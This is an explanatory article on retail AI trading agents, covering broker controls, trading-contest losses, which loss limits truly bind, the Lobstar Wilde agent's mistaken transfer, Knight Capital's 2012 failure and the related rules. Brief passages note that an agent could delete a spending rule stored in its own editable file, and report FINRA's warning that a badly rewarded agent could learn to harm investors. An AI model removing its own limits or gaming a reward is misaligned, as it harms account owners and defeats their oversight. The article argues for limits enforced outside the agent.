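In 2026, five American companies began letting retail customers connect AI agents to their trading accounts. None offers anything like a barrier certificate, so a monitor has nothing to test. Customers rely on simpler limits, such as a separate account, a cap on the size of each trade, or a request for approval. Some of these limits strictly bound losses, while others only appear to.

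### What the companies offer

Robinhood launched its Agentic Trading service on 27 May. A customer connects an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to other software. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances and order history of all the customer's accounts, but it can trade only in a separate account that the customer funds. The comparison website Finder reports that Robinhood let agents trade only shares at first and has since added options and crypto.

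Trade approvals are on by default, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, but customers can let the agent trade without them. With approvals on, the agent only proposes trades, so it is not strictly a trading agent.

Finder also compared the disclosures of all five companies.

| Company | Where the agent trades | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | Separate account | Approvals, and a notification for each trade |
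| Public | Public's own brokerage system | Customer approves each agent before it starts |
| SoFi (Composer) | Not specified | Customer sets the trading rules and can backtest them |
| Coinbase | Separate sub-account | Caps on capital and trade size, and a choice of permitted assets |
| Webull | Customer's main account | Customer checks orders and positions |

None of these controls directly limits the account's loss or drawdown. All five companies hold the customer responsible for losses, and Robinhood adds that it does not supervise or audit the agents. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers American brokerage accounts for up to $500,000 when a broker fails and assets are missing, but it does not cover a fall in the price of shares an agent bought.

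### How such agents have traded

The best-known public test is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the startup Nof1. Its first season began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days. Six language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade without human input, according to Jiemian News' *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*. They traded cryptocurrencies with leverage, using only numerical market data. The final values below are calculated from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*.

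| Model | Final account value | Loss from start |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | none |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | 31% |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | 57% |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | 63% |

Four accounts would have breached a 10% limit on loss from the starting balance, and all six would have breached a 10% limit on drawdown. Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money by 27 October, so Qwen finished at least 38% below its peak and DeepSeek at least 47% below.

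Leverage explains much of this. Two days into the contest, DeepSeek held about $73,000 of positions on an account of $14,038, according to CCN's *Best AI for Crypto Profits?* (2025). With leverage of 5.2, a 2% fall in the price of its coins was enough to lose 10% of the account. Trading fees were also high. Qwen paid $1,654 and Gemini $1,331, each more than the $1,000 total loss that a 10% limit would have allowed.

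The ranking of the six models may be mostly luck. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated random trading in the same coins with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model did at its peak in late October. By the end, none of the six models' results stood out from the random ones.

In a later contest, eight models traded US technology shares in four two-week competitions, again with $10,000 each time. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the accounts together lost about a third of their money. The article also cites a count of 11 such contests, and the median model made money in only two of them.

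Private users have published less. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes a software engineer whose agent gained about 7% in 30 days with simulated money, while the S&P 500 gained about 4.5%. The agent's drawdown reached 22% during that period.

Somewhat newer models did better in one test, though it used past prices. In *AI cannot pick stocks*, Klement discusses a Tsinghua University experiment that ran ten models on Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026, with the companies' identities hidden. Five of them beat the market index. After the researchers removed returns due to general portfolio characteristics, only Claude Opus 4.7 showed any skill at picking shares, worth 0.2% in total.

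These models all date from 2025 or early 2026, and their successors may trade better. But a higher return would not show that an agent respects a loss limit. DeepSeek, for example, doubled its money in nine days, then lost nearly all of the gain in the following week.

### What each limit guarantees

The available account limits and the common practice of halting an agent after a set loss differ mainly in whether they take effect before or after money is at risk.

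| Limit | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account, no borrowing or short positions | The loss cannot exceed the deposit | Any drawdown within the account |
| Cap on the size of each trade | One purchase cannot lose more than the cap | The total of many trades |
| Halt after a set loss | The agent stops once the account has lost that much | Losses in a gap or on positions it still holds |
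| Approval of each trade | No trade happens without a person's consent | Whether that person notices a bad trade |
| Notification of each trade | Nothing | Everything until the owner reacts |

Of these limits, only the separate account bounds the total loss by itself. Suppose a customer with $50,000 in cash wants to lose no more than 10% of it and deposits $5,000 for the agent. The agent can spend only the cash in that account, and its shares can't be worth less than zero, so the customer can lose at most $5,000. This bound holds through any price gap, as does the bound from drawdown modulation with an assumed worst return of −100%.

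The bound covers only one deposit, so a customer who refills the account after each loss can lose the sum of all the deposits. The bound also applies to loss from the customer's starting wealth, not to drawdown, which is measured from peak wealth. If the agent turns the $5,000 into $8,000, the customer's total wealth rises to $53,000, and losing the whole account would then be a drawdown of 15%. To keep the drawdown limit at 10%, the customer would have to withdraw $2,700, leaving the agent with $5,300.

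Derivatives can cause losses larger than the deposit. Robinhood warns that certain complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. For example, an agent might sell someone the right to buy 100 shares at $50 each without owning the shares. If a takeover bid lifts the price to $120, the position loses $7,000, which is more than the account contains. When Robinhood's agents could buy only shares, the deposit capped losses as long as the account could not borrow or sell short. With options, whether the deposit caps losses depends on which strategies the broker permits. At Webull, where the agent uses the main account, the cap is at best everything in that account.

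### Why a halt is a trigger

A halt requires an agent to close its positions after a set loss, such as 5%. Suppose an account of 100 has an exposure of 300. If the price falls gradually, the halt triggers at a 1.7% drop, and the account keeps about 95. If the price instead opens 4% below the previous close, the account has lost 12 before the agent can sell anything.

The worst moment for the gap is just before the halt would have acted. If the account has already lost almost 5 and still has an exposure of three times its value, a 4% gap takes another 12% of the remaining 95. The total loss is then 16.4%, more than three times the stated limit. With leverage L, a halt at a loss of h and a gap of size g, the loss can reach

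h + (1 − h) × L × g.

An owner can use this formula to include the halt in a worst-case guarantee. To keep the total loss within 10% with a halt at 5%, leverage can be at most 1.32 if the largest possible gap is 4%, or 0.26 if it is 20%. The agent must also be able to sell everything at the price after the gap.

Some halts only block new orders, so the account can still lose money on positions it already holds. Others reset every morning, so a halt that allows a 5% loss each day lets an account lose half its value in 14 days, even if prices never gap.

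A cap on trade size has a similar weakness because it doesn't limit the total amount traded. In the contest on US shares, Qwen made 1,418 trades in two weeks under one set of instructions. With a cap of $100 per trade, those trades could have totaled $141,800, about 14 times its starting money.

### The agent that gave away its holdings

Lobstar Wilde was an AI agent with its own crypto wallet and social media account. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built it in February 2026, put $50,000 in the wallet and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of this coin and sent it to people who asked for money online.

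On 22 February a stranger asked for about $320 to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent its entire holding of the coin. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) traced the error to a crash earlier that day. A software tool's name had exceeded a 200-character limit, which made the agent's session impossible to reload. Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent learned from them that it had a habit of giving coins away, but not that it already owned 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook all 52 million for the new purchase and sent them.

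The coin's price was changing quickly, and estimates of the loss range from the agent's figure of about $250,000 to Pash's $450,000. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient sold the coins within about 15 minutes for only $40,000, probably because there were too few buyers. Valuing such a large share of a small coin's supply at the latest price greatly overstates what its owner could get for it, so even the account value, on which any loss limit is based, was uncertain.

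Market models don't cover this failure, because the loss did not require any price to move. In Hsieh's recursion, account value changes only through returns and costs, and a filter that checks only trades would miss a gift. An owner could extend the safety condition by counting each transfer as a certain loss of the full amount. With a 10% limit and a peak account value of $250,000, the filter would then have blocked any transfer above $25,000.

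A $500 cap on each transfer, enforced by the wallet, would have been simpler and would have limited this loss to $500. The wallet would also need a daily cap, since an agent can repeat a mistake. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would also have revealed the error, but only if the agent or its software did so.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of old code on one of its servers. Its software followed fixed rules and did not learn. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

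The faulty program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had installed new code for it on seven of eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a signal that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter used to trigger that stop and had not retested the function.

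When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. To fill 212 small customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of some shares and owing $3.15 billion of others. Its trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the volume.

Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check could have stopped the error almost at once. The account where the unwanted positions collected had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At that morning's average rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have acted within about a second.

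Knight relied on people to watch a monitoring screen. The screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that named the Power Peg error, and nobody acted on them.

### A limit the agent cannot change

Both failures show why a separate component has to enforce the limit. A safety filter's guarantee no longer applies if the agent can raise the threshold, switch the filter off or reach the market by another route.

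An instruction in the agent's prompt or notes is not a limit in this sense. Lobstar Wilde was instructed to make no mistakes, but this had no effect on the size of its transfers. The agent could also edit the file that defined its character, so it could have deleted a spending rule stored there. Similarly, if the only safeguard is an instruction to ask the owner for approval, the agent can misread the instruction or lose it in a restart. The agent's mistakes cannot remove the safeguard if the broker refuses every order that the customer has not confirmed.

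The component must also read the balance directly from the blockchain or the broker's records before the order goes out, which Knight's monitoring screen could not do. A filter that had relied on Lobstar Wilde's own report of its holdings would have approved the transfer as a gift of $300.

Robinhood's separate account meets most of these conditions, because the company's systems decide which account an agent may trade in. Quartz (2026) reports that Robinhood's credit card for agents has a similar design, with a spending limit that only the customer controls. Either protection could fail if the customer also lets the agent use a browser logged in to Robinhood, since the agent might then be able to deposit more money or change the settings.

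### What the law requires

The main American rule on such controls is rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. It applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to block orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold set in advance for each customer and for the broker itself. The broker must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size and orders that appear to be duplicates. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's agent may not adjust them. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the agency's first case under the rule.

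The rule covers computer-generated orders, according to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), so it also covers an AI agent's orders for shares on an exchange. It does not cover futures, and it would not have helped Lobstar Wilde, which used no broker. The controls need only be "reasonably designed", and SEC staff let brokers set each threshold using their business judgment. Brokers must be able to justify their choices, and FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a 2026 summary by the brokerage industry's own regulator, reports that some firms have failed to do so.

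Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have trading limits and to prevent erroneous orders. In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a briefing on how national authorities should supervise these firms, which covers testing and pre-trade controls and touches on AI. The briefing is not binding, as CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading counts as algorithmic even when people intervene, if an algorithm sets any part of the order, such as its size or timing. An agent whose owner approves every trade could therefore still fall under the definition, but the duties apply to investment firms, not to their private customers.

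American authorities have so far mostly raised questions about AI agents. According to Finder, FINRA warned in its 2026 regulatory report that an agent with a badly designed reward could learn to make decisions that harm investors. In June the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC who is accountable for an agent's decisions, and whether a broker's duties still apply when another company's AI places the trade. Finder had found no public reply from the SEC.

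None of these rules requires anyone to prove a bound on the probability that an agent will breach its loss limit. The market access rule requires hard thresholds, but only to limit the broker's financial exposure. An agent could lose a customer's entire $5,000 deposit without exceeding any of them.
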